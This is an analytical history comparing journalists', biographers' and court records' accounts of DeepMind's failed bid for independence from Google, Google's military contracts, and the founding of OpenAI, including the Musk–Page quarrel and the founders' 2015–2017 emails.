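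In 2018 the talks produced a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal that comes before the full contract. It would have given DeepMind $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year, more than two and a half times what the company lost in 2018. That would have looked less generous by 2024, when DeepMind's staff alone cost £1.01 billion, or about $1.3 billion. The proposed deal collapsed in 2019.

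While the talks were still going on, Google took over DeepMind's health division. Suleyman had started the division in 2016, with an app to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse, and had set up an independent panel to review its work. Mike Bracken, a panel member, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly for show, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, disagreed and said its members could speak freely. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the division, and the hospitals got three days' notice.

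The panel dealt with patients' privacy rather than AGI, but the case is useful because Hodson could check the notice period against records released under freedom of information law. The case also shows that Google was willing to take over a DeepMind project that had its own independent panel. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever connect patients' data with Google accounts or services. DeepMind said in 2019 that the move did not give Google's other products access to the data.

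### Hodson, Olson and Mallaby compared

Journalists had reported parts of this struggle before Mallaby did. In May 2021, Olson, then at the Wall Street Journal, broke the news that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, The Verge's summary of her story, says the founders had suggested a nonprofit legal structure because they believed no single company should control powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put in. Ten people familiar with Hassabis's time at Google told Reuters (2025) that he and his co-founders had tried to protect DeepMind from interference by its parent company.

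| Account | Sources | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hodson, 2019 | 25 people, most of them anonymous | A signed agreement gives an Ethics Board control of AGI |
| Olson, 2021 | People familiar with the plans | The founders wanted a structure like a nonprofit's, and Google refused |
| Metz and colleagues, 2023 | More than 80 people for the whole article | The founders tried to leave in 2017, and Google raised their pay |
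| Reuters, 2025 | Ten people | Hassabis worked for several years to spin DeepMind off or run it independently |
| Mallaby, 2026 | Internal documents and interviews | A nine-member board, a $1 billion pledge and a $15 billion term sheet |

These accounts broadly agree, although they may share some sources. They disagree about when the talks ended. Mallaby writes that Project Mario collapsed in 2019, but Olson reports that DeepMind did not tell its staff until late April 2021. The two sides may have kept discussing a weaker arrangement after the large deal failed, or managers may have delayed telling staff. In its statement to The Verge, DeepMind said only that it had explored different structures over the years and had kept its "operational autonomy".

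Hodson's article is the hardest to reconcile with the others. It describes the Ethics Board in the present tense, as a body that still protected DeepMind, more than three years after the board's only known meeting. Hodson's sources may have been telling him what the contract said. But DeepMind was negotiating with Google at about that time, so someone on its side had reason to make its legal position sound strong. Hodson did write that the question of who controlled DeepMind was reaching "a crunch point". A source also told him that Alphabet had delayed the founders' final payments from the sale by two years.

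Mallaby used internal documents and interviews with Hassabis and Suleyman. The $15 billion figure probably comes from a document, since the parties put it in a term sheet, and the division of board seats was probably written down too. The accounts of Hoffman's pledge and Pichai's reasons for objecting depend more on people's memories. Hassabis and Suleyman had fallen out by the time Mallaby interviewed them, so a claim they both make is more convincing than one only one of them makes. But they were on the same side in these talks, so neither is a neutral witness about Pichai.

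### The price of the conditions

The founders' refusal of a larger payout from Facebook is good evidence that they cared about their safety conditions, because people seldom give up money for a motive they don't have. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had published Facebook's figure. Hodson estimates that Hassabis's shares from the sale were worth about £100 million, and a man with that much may not greatly miss the extra money. Hassabis also preferred Google for its computers and its understanding of AI, so he might have chosen it without any conditions.

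The four years of talks are some evidence that the founders' concern about safety was sincere, since they kept raising the subject with an owner who could have replaced them, long after the sale had made them rich. But most founders who sell their company would like to have it back. A nine-member board would have made AGI safer if the founders were right about the danger, and it would have given them more control either way. Why they stayed in 2017 is just as unclear. They may have stayed for the money, or because they still hoped for the deal they nearly got a year later.

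The case against the conditions themselves is much clearer. DeepMind's founders had asked for outsiders to watch Google. Google accepted a board, which Facebook would not do, but the board met only once. According to Olson, by 2021 a different body, the Advanced Technology Review Council, was to oversee DeepMind's future work, and most of its members were senior Google executives.

Google may not have broken any contract. If the agreement applied only to AGI, it had not yet taken effect, and Google would have good reason not to announce AGI, since doing so would mean losing control of the technology. The founders had the most bargaining power before they signed, when at least two rich companies wanted to buy DeepMind. They could have asked for a board that was already working on the day of the sale, with named members and a say over ordinary research, but they accepted a promise about AGI,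 which did not yet exist. After the sale, they had little to bargain with except their staff's loyalty.

### What became of the military condition

The ban on military use did not depend on AGI, so it should have been easier to enforce. Hassabis and Suleyman signed an open letter in August 2017 that asked the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons, according to Kumar (2017), in *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*. Founders and chief executives of about 100 companies signed it. For several years Google's policy moved in the same direction. In 2018, after employees protested and several resigned, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It then published principles that ruled out work on weapons and surveillance.

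Google reversed this policy gradually. The Next Web lists the steps:

- In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon contract for cloud computing.
- In February 2025 it removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition for leadership in AI.
- In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a service that ran on Gemini, Google's main AI model.
- In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

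By then it was no longer clear what the founders' condition covered. Google had merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023, and the combined laboratory developed Gemini. A ban on the military use of DeepMind's technology would now have applied to Gemini, Google's most important AI product. If Google ever formally ended the condition, it did not announce it publicly.

The April agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose". International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but denies Google the right to veto the government's lawful decisions. That makes the limits hard to enforce. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government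 asks, whereas OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own.

Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the agreement, but this time Google's leaders did not give way. Google did withdraw from a separate drone swarm programme. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced agreements on classified networks with eight companies on 1 May, so it might not have changed much for the Pentagon if Google had refused the larger deal. But the condition set by DeepMind's founders did not depend on what other companies did.

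Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, tried to stop the agreement from inside the company and later resigned. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he asked many senior people known for their concern about AI ethics and safety to act, and nearly all declined. He also reports that Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed". The passage on weapons had been gone for more than a year by then, so Hassabis may have meant the principles' general spirit.

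Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that his successor as head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, answers to Pichai. According to Fortune's August report, employees in London wondered whether Hassabis would keep any real influence. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that she left over the company's current military contracts, not over fears of an AI apocalypse.

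## OpenAI's founding as its founders recall it

Musk and Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015, four months after DeepMind's oversight board met at SpaceX. In most accounts of the preceding months, Musk quarrels with Page at a party, dines with Altman and a few researchers at the Rosewood hotel in Silicon Valley, and hires Sutskever away from Google.

*Genius Makers* gives Musk the leading role. Penguin Random House's summary describes OpenAI as "a new lab founded by Silicon Valley kingpin Elon Musk". Publishers' summaries simplify, but Musk is also the main person raising alarm about AI in the book, and his distrust of Page was already part of the story in 2021.

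In 2023, the New York Times article and a biography of Musk by Walter Isaacson, who had spent time with him while writing it, both dramatized that distrust. They describe what looks like the same quarrel but date it two years apart.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at a three-day party that Musk's wife gave for his 44th birthday, in July 2015, at a resort in the Napa Valley. On the first night, Musk and Page, friends for more than a decade, talked about artificial intelligence. Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that if that happened, the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life forms of the future. Musk later described the insult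 as "the last straw".

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, was a guest at the party and published his own account six years before the Times did. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) gives the date as 18 July 2015. Tegmark and his wife had dinner with Page and Page's wife. Page and Musk began their debate later, after cocktails, and it went on into the small hours as more people gathered to listen.

Tegmark's account of Page's position is fuller than the others. Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form. He believed the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. He worried that paranoia about AI would delay this future or lead to a military takeover of the technology. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital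 life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused him of being a specieist, but that does not answer the question, because even someone who values silicon and human minds equally needs a reason to expect the new ones to be good.

Tegmark had some reason to favour Musk, who had pledged at a conference Tegmark organised six months earlier to fund a research programme on AI safety. But he describes Page warmly and takes his argument seriously, so he does not seem to have slanted the story much.

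*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), adapted from the biography, places the quarrel at Musk's 2013 birthday party, also in the Napa Valley. In this version, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk calls human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page accuses him of bias towards his own species, and Musk answers, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

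| Account | Date of the quarrel | Who it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | 18 July 2015 | Tegmark, who was there |
| Isaacson, 2023 | Musk's birthday party in 2013 | Probably Musk |
| Metz and colleagues, 2023 | July 2015 | Two guests, and a later remark by Musk |
| Musk's testimony, 2026 | 2015 | Musk, under oath |

At least one outlet noticed the conflict between the dates. International Business Times UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* pointed out that Isaacson had dated the fight to 2013, but did not say which date was right.

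Mallaby may also date the party to 2013. The LessWrong reviewer quotes a fragment of his book that begins "in 2013, Elon Musk's wife, Talulah Riley" and then mentions her television role as a robot who massacres humans. Metz and colleagues mention the same role when they introduce the party, which they date to 2015, so Mallaby is probably describing the same event. But the fragment mentions neither Page nor a party. If Mallaby took the date from Isaacson, his book is also not independent evidence for it.

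The evidence for 2015 is much stronger than the evidence for 2013. Tegmark wrote within two years of the party, gave an exact day, and had no stake in which year it was. The two guests who spoke to the Times reporters add less support than they seem to, since one of them may have been Tegmark. The two accounts also differ slightly on the night of the quarrel. Since 18 July 2015 was a Saturday, the quarrel took place on the second night, not the first, if the party ran from Friday to Sunday.

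Isaacson's date probably came from Musk. Fortune (2023), in a September summary of the biography, reports that Musk told Isaacson about his disagreements with Page. However, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that the exchange took place in 2015. Either Musk has given two different years, or Isaacson assigned the wrong year to a story Musk had not dated.

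Musk and Page probably argued about AI for years, had the famous argument in July 2015, and someone later misdated it to 2013. Isaacson writes that Musk often stayed at Page's house and raised the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" in their late-night conversations, and a "last straw" implies earlier quarrels. There could have been two such quarrels, but it would be quite a coincidence for the same unusual insult to come up at two birthday parties in the same valley.

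### What depends on the date

Isaacson uses the quarrel to explain Musk's attempt to stop Google from buying DeepMind. He writes that Musk was "therefore dismayed" when he heard of Google's plans at the end of 2013. Musk and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise money for a rival deal, and during a party in Los Angeles they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype with Hassabis. Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI. If the quarrel took place in 2015, it cannot explain Musk's attempt to stop the purchase, although the earlier late-night conversations might.

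Musk told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" But *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 to suggest that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first, nearly eight weeks before the July party that Tegmark describes. The quarrel there, in which Altman had no part, cannot have started a project he had already proposed.

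The insult may still have made Musk more willing to fund the project. A quarrel in 2013 could instead have shaped his general outlook, but it would then be odd to call it the reason he founded a laboratory two years later.

Musk's fear of AI in either year can be explained without a quarrel. According to Isaacson, Hassabis's warning in 2012 had already persuaded Musk to invest $5 million in DeepMind. On 4 January 2015, at Tegmark's conference in Puerto Rico, Musk pledged money for safety research, and Tegmark's book has a photograph of him taken moments later. In May, the month of Altman's email, he urged President Obama to regulate AI. Isaacson quotes him saying that Obama understood the danger but was not going to do anything about it.

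Metz and colleagues put the quarrel, the end of the friendship and the dinner with Altman one after another, so readers are likely to take the quarrel as the cause of the dinner. The reporters may not have known about Altman's email, which became public only after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. A later Big Think account repeats the sequence and makes the link more explicit by stating that the two men reportedly stopped speaking "because of" the argument. It probably retells the Times article rather than adding separate evidence.

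### When the friendship ended

Metz and colleagues write that Musk and Page stopped speaking soon after the party. But in the same article they report that both men were at a meeting at SpaceX on 14 August, less than four weeks after the date Tegmark gives for the party. Both statements can be true if "soon" means a few weeks, or if the two men didn't speak to each other at the meeting.

Musk gave a different reason in April 2026, when he testified that Page had cut him off after he recruited Sutskever. Fortune's summary of Isaacson's biography also dates the real break to Sutskever's hiring, so Musk seems to have told this part of the story consistently. But both versions probably come from him, and neither Isaacson nor the Times reporters quote Page on the subject.

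Musk's explanation fits the SpaceX meeting better, because if the friendship lasted until Sutskever left, the two men would still have been friends in August. It would also mean that they stayed friends after fighting about human extinction and fell out later over Sutskever's hiring. That is plausible, since Google had paid $44 million for Sutskever and his two partners less than three years earlier. But Musk had a reason to emphasise the hiring in court, where he was trying to show how much he had contributed to OpenAI.

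### The dinner at the Rosewood

The dinner was at the Rosewood Sand Hill, a luxury hotel near the offices of many venture capital firms. Brockman dates it to August 2015 in a blog post he wrote before OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019 and long before the lawsuit. He lists the guests as Musk, Altman, Sutskever, himself and "a handful of others". Everyone brought ideas, but he remembers Musk and Altman as the two with a clear vision, which was to build AI safely and for the good of humanity.

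Brockman's date for the dinner agrees with the Times article, which puts it a few weeks after the party. Isaacson describes a small dinner in Palo Alto, the town next to the hotel, where Musk and Altman decided to found a nonprofit laboratory and named it OpenAI. He is probably describing the same evening, though he also writes that Musk was hosting a series of dinners about AI safety. Brockman remembers a less definite outcome, with OpenAI at that point "just an idea" without a team.

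Writers have also compressed the events around the dinner. In a December article on the feud between Musk and Altman, Fortune (2023) writes that Google "had just acquired DeepMind" when the two men dined, but Google had bought it about eighteen months earlier. Isaacson places DeepMind's board meeting at SpaceX before Musk's dinners and his conversation with Obama in May, and writes that Musk started the dinners because he thought the board was worthless. If the board met on 14 August, as the Times reporters write, the meeting cannot have led to anything Musk did in May.

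Nobody seems to have established whether the Rosewood dinner came before or after the board meeting. The order matters to Hassabis's complaint that Musk used what he heard at SpaceX to betray him. If the dinner came first, Musk welcomed DeepMind's founders to his offices after discussing a rival laboratory with the people who would run it. If the dinner came second, Altman had still suggested a rival almost three months before the board met.

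Isaacson gives the fullest account of what the diners discussed. They asked whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems controlled by large corporations or with many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer, because competing systems would check one another. Musk therefore wanted to publish the source code so that many people could build on it. He told Isaacson that he wanted "a Linux version of AI", referring to the operating system that anyone may copy and change.

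This is nearly the opposite of the plan that Mallaby attributes to Hassabis, in which one careful group would build AGI before anyone else. The two plans also address different dangers. Many competing systems would make it harder for one company to dominate, but they would do less to stop a machine from escaping human control. They might even make an escape more likely, since each new system would be another chance for someone to make a mistake. Musk had argued with Page about machines destroying humanity, but openness mainly addresses the fear that Page would own the machines.

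It is hard to tell how much openness mattered to the others at the table. Brockman's description of the shared vision mentions safety and benefit to humanity, but not openness. By 2023, when Isaacson's book came out, Musk was complaining that OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose, so he had reason to remember openness as central. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury in 2026 that there was no record of anyone promising Musk that everything would be open source, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026).

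### Recruiting Sutskever and the first team

After the dinner, Brockman and Altman began to gather a team. Brockman, an engineer with no training in machine learning, had just left the payments company Stripe. He writes that the project still lacked a "technical visionary" in AI. Sutskever had been at the dinner but had evidently not yet agreed to join.

Sutskever and Musk had also both attended an earlier event, the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. The caption to the group photograph in Tegmark's book lists them along with Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman. Tegmark had designed the conference to bring leading researchers together with people who worried about AI. Sutskever's attendance is only modest evidence that he was interested in safety before anyone offered him a job at OpenAI, because the conference was free, took place at a beach resort, and had attracted several of his colleagues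 from Google.

Musk credits himself with hiring Sutskever, and Fortune also writes that he "poached" Sutskever from Google. Brockman, in his post, attributes the recruiting to himself and Altman. Both accounts can be partly right, since Musk may have helped persuade one important candidate while Brockman and Altman did the daily work. But Sutskever was the hire that everyone would most like to claim, and each man remembers the recruiting he did himself.

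Sutskever's reasons for joining OpenAI are less clear. Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted by the LessWrong reviewer, that Sutskever loved OpenAI partly because it "revered engineers", whereas academics tend to look down on engineering. Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". Brockman independently supports Mallaby's description of the culture, writing in another post that valuing research and engineering equally was a founding principle. But Sutskever may have come to love this culture after he arrived, in which case it does not explain why he left Google.

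Pay must have made the move easier. OpenAI's 2016 tax return lists Sutskever's pay at more than $1.9 million. Musk gave the laboratory at least $38 million over the years, according to Roytburg. The founders' recollections don't emphasise pay, but this shows little about how much it mattered, because people who join a nonprofit to benefit humanity seldom bring up a good salary unprompted.

Brockman gives the most detailed account of his own motives. He first became interested in AI during a gap year after high school, when he read a paper by the computing pioneer Alan Turing and wrote a chatbot that could talk convincingly only about the weather. He gave it up because nobody had techniques that would make it work. He writes that at OpenAI he had found a problem that was "more important to me than my role within it". Safety was part of the vision that impressed him at the dinner, but he had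 wanted to build a thinking machine long before then.

Metz and colleagues write that Dario Amodei, a researcher with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, was also "on hand when OpenAI was born". He joined the staff and later objected that a deal with Microsoft was making the laboratory too commercial. In 2021 he and about 15 others started Anthropic, which they intended to run with much tighter controls. Their departure is stronger evidence of concern about safety than an interview would be, because they gave up good jobs at a leading laboratory. But they left more than five years after the founding, and their reasons for leaving may have differed from their reasons for joining.

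Recollections of the first team's plans also differ. Brockman says on a Farnam Street podcast page that an early retreat in the Napa Valley produced a three-step technical plan that OpenAI has followed for a decade. In the Big Think account, someone from the laboratory says they knew why they wanted to do it but "had no idea how". The account describes them as floundering, experimenting with video games and spending too much time on a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. The team may have had a broad plan without knowing how to carry it out. However, after a decade of success, people can easily remember the ideas that worked as the plan and forget the rest.

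### Fear of Google

Distrust of Google has the widest support among the motives that the founders remember. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "there was no counterbalance". He was exaggerating, since Facebook and Baidu had their own laboratories by then, but Google did employ Hinton and Sutskever and owned DeepMind. In his May email, Altman also named Google as the company to beat. Even Savitt, whose job was to discredit Musk, told the jury that Musk's ultimate concern was winning the AI race with Google.

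Musk and Altman have stopped speaking and have fought each other in court, so their agreement on this is some evidence that it is true. They also agree that safety came up from the start. Brockman, in a recollection that predates any lawsuit between the founders, described safety as part of the vision at the dinner.

It is impossible to tell from these recollections how far the founders were driven by fear of Google and how far by a wish to beat it. Either motive would have led a founder to want a rival laboratory, and even one who envied Page's lead would probably remember worrying that Page would be careless with AGI. Mallaby thinks resentment played a part. He writes that Musk was still bitter a year after DeepMind rejected his bid, and that Musk denounced Hassabis as an evil genius on the grounds that Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

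## OpenAI's founding in emails and sworn testimony

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of the emails its founders sent one another from May 2015 onwards. They wrote the early ones before OpenAI had achieved anything and long before anyone had reason to expect a court case. The emails are therefore a good check on what the founders remembered later, although the people who released them were trying to win an argument.

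### Who released the emails

The documents came out in four batches:

- In March 2024, soon after Musk first sued, OpenAI posted some emails on its website.
- In November 2024, more emails became public through filings in the federal court in California that was hearing the case.
- On 13 December 2024, OpenAI published a second selection with its own commentary.
- In April and May 2026, the trial exhibits became public.

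*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts the first three batches of emails in date order and marks those that OpenAI itself released. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the exhibits up to 1 May.

The emails that OpenAI itself selected need the most care. The first email in its December post, titled "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit" (OpenAI, 2024), is from 20 November 2015, when Musk suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. The post leaves out an email from the same month, now a trial exhibit, in which Musk proposed an independent "pure play 501c3", meaning a charity under American tax law. He mentions a great call with Brockman, probably the one that Brockman followed up on 22 November, so the charity seems to have been his later idea. Without that email, a reader could conclude that Musk had never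 wanted a pure nonprofit.

OpenAI also removed names and remarks. It blacked out all six entries in a list of possible board members that Brockman sent Musk in January 2018. The fuller copy in the archive includes Brockman's comment that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry group, "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

### The emails before the launch

The main emails deal with four subjects. "Accidents" here means AI that escapes human control or does harm that its makers did not intend.

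| Date | Writer | Subject | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Altman | Whether to start a laboratory | Rivalry with Google |
| 24 June 2015 | Altman | Mission, governance and pay | Concentrated power, with some attention to accidents and pay |
| October and November 2015 | Altman and Musk | Who must approve a release | Accidents and control |
| 11 December 2015 | Altman | DeepMind's expected counteroffers | Pay and rivalry |
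| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever | How open to be | Accidents and misuse |
| 22 February 2016 | Musk | Salaries and DeepMind | Rivalry and concentrated power |
| 20 September 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman | Control of a new company | Concentrated power |

On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought it could recruit many of the top 50 or so people. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and employees would be paid like those at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

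Altman did not explain why Google should not be first, and Musk needed little explanation. Altman's note rests on the same premise as the plan Mallaby attributes to Hassabis, that someone will build AGI whatever careful people do, and it uses the same model. Pay comes up in the first message, before the project had a name or any staff.

Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. He wanted the laboratory to build general AI before anyone else did and to give ordinary people the benefit of it. He called this "individual empowerment" and thought that spreading the technology widely was the safest course. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology. Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was not obvious.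 Researchers would receive a competitive salary and a stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. The value of that stake would not depend on what they built, which Altman thought would reduce the conflict of interest.

He also wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". This confirms that the subject came up at the start, but Altman was writing to a rich man known to fear AI, and he wanted that man's help. The plan covers power in more detail, though not quite consistently. Altman wanted AI to empower individuals, yet he would have left the hardest decisions to five people he had picked.

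Musk replied that night, "Agree on all", so he had accepted the mission and the governance plan more than three weeks before the quarrel with Page that he later called the reason OpenAI exists.

In October Altman proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first two members and perhaps three more within a year. He called it the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. On 20 November he suggested that the bylaws require the directors' consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that the researchers' contracts mention this. This is the best evidence in the early emails that the founders thought about accidents, because it is a specific rule rather than a general expression of concern. It had a similar weakness to DeepMind's oversight board, since the people running the laboratory would also have decided whether to approve a dangerous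 release. It is unclear whether the bylaws ever included the rule.

Musk's emails from November are more emotional. He suggested the name "Freemind", to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He offered to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla if necessary, because AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence and "action should follow belief". He wrote this privately to a partner who already agreed with him, so he had less reason to exaggerate than in interviews or in court.

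### The public announcement

On 8 December Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. In his draft, he described a nonprofit that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity and keep its power from becoming "overly concentrated". He also warned applicants that the pay was low compared with what others would offer. According to The Verge, the final version stayed fairly close to this draft.

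The drafts do not mention Google or DeepMind, though the founders brought them up constantly in private. Brockman had said in November that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field "as a neutral group" and to talk about humanity winning rather than any one company, because he thought this would appeal most to the researchers they hoped to hire. The public language about humanity was therefore partly a recruiting strategy, though that does not make it insincere. The opening paragraphs also omit accidents, although the full announcement warned that human-level AI could damage society if built or used badly.

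The founders' public and private statements differed more about money. Brockman's early draft of the announcement evidently gave a figure of $100 million. Musk thought this would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and told him to say $1 billion. He promised to cover whatever others did not provide, and the announcement used his figure. In February 2016, Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, with $10 million a year from Altman and $5 million a year from others, for a total of $105 million, close to the figure in Brockman's draft.

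### The counteroffers

On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers the next day to try to kill the project. He wrote that DeepMind staff were "literally cornering people at NIPS", the annual machine learning conference. He wanted to raise everyone's pay at OpenAI immediately by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He believed the mission motivated them all, but thought the money would be a good signal.

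Musk first asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes. Altman replied at 12:15 that he had "just" given his word. The announcement was due at 1:30, so OpenAI seems to have had a firm commitment from its research leader for little more than an hour beforehand.

Altman was passing on a rumour, and none of the published emails is from anyone at DeepMind who made such an offer. The best evidence for checking it is a message about pay that Brockman sent Musk on 21 February 2016. He wrote that OpenAI had first offered its founding team $175,000 each, then raised this by $100,000 the day after the launch and in return asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

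Brockman also listed what competitors were paying or offering. "John", almost certainly the researcher John Schulman, had an offer of $250,000 a year from DeepMind and thought he could easily get $300,000. Facebook had verbally offered another founder, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million. Goodfellow was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares at Google. Brockman also mentioned the numbers that Google "threw at Ilya", but didn't say what they were.

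The only DeepMind offer on the list is lower than OpenAI's new salary of $275,000. It may date from before the launch, or DeepMind may have offered other people more. But on this evidence, the largest sums came from Facebook and Google itself. The list also helps explain the 2016 tax return, since Goodfellow's $600,000 bonus equals the yearly value of the shares he was giving up at Google.

### Openness and DeepMind in 2016

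On 2 January 2016 Hassabis emailed Musk, objecting to interviews in which Musk had praised open-source AI. The archive omits Hassabis's name, but a trial exhibit identifies him as the sender. He argued that openness would not solve the safety problem and might make AI more dangerous, and linked to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex.

Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever, who explained the risk described in the essay. If an AI could go very quickly from modest abilities to overwhelming ones (a "hard takeoff"), and if safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For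 the time being, he still favoured sharing everything "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Musk's one-word email, sent in a hurry on a Saturday morning, would be weak evidence of his beliefs by itself, but he accepted limits on openness at least twice more. He had agreed in full to Altman's plan of June 2015, which left open what the laboratory would publish. In March 2016, Brockman showed him a reply to a fact-checker at Wired. The reply said it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, and Musk wrote back, "Sounds good". Musk did care about openness, as his suggestion of the name "Freemind" shows, but he does not seem to have regarded it as an unbreakable promise at the time.

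In February 2016, Brockman's message about salaries drew an outburst from Musk, who told him to pay whatever it took because otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind". Musk said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His reply mixed worry about losing to a rival with fear of being ruled by its AI, and the two are also hard to separate in his later recollections.

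In April 2016 Musk gave a calmer explanation for creating OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg had called fears like Musk's hysterical, and an assistant to a New York Times columnist asked Musk for a response. He wrote that AI required caution and that its power should not belong to any one company or person. He added, "That is why we created OpenAI." He did not mention Page, perhaps because their quarrel was private and he was writing for a newspaper.

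### The dispute over control in 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided that OpenAI needed far more money. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. In July Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and that night Musk told the others it was time for the next step.

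They then had to settle who would control the new company. At the end of August Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reported that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable condition was that no single person could have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company. That month he approved withholding his usual quarterly donation of $5 million.

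The two sides nevertheless came close to a deal. In September, Sutskever and Brockman proposed a table of shareholdings that gave Musk 51.2% and the other three founders about 11% each. On 13 September Musk asked for the right to appoint four directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He calculated that he would have a quarter of the influence on a board of 16. OpenAI's commentary quotes his words about initial control but omits "but this will change quickly", although the complete email appears below it.

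OpenAI's commentary also attributes to Zilis a message calling Musk "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%. The archive attributes it to Brockman, which fits the conversation better because the message answers Zilis's questions. An admission by Zilis, Musk's own associate, would be stronger evidence than a remark by Brockman, whom Musk later sued.

On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email that Brockman also signed. They wrote that the deal would give Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but they wrote that he had shown them during the negotiation that it was extremely important to him. They reminded him that he feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". They said they feared it too, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

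They also did not understand why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected with his political goals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* stresses this part of the email, which OpenAI's commentary does not discuss. Two days after the email, according to Zilis, Altman said he had lost a lot of trust in the pair and found their messages childish at times.

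The email is mainly about concentrated power, and accidents come up only in a comparison. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from objecting sooner. They compared this to AI experts ignoring safety because they do not really believe they will build AGI. The admission makes the email more credible because it reflected badly on them. But they also stood to gain, since any power Musk gave up would go partly to them.

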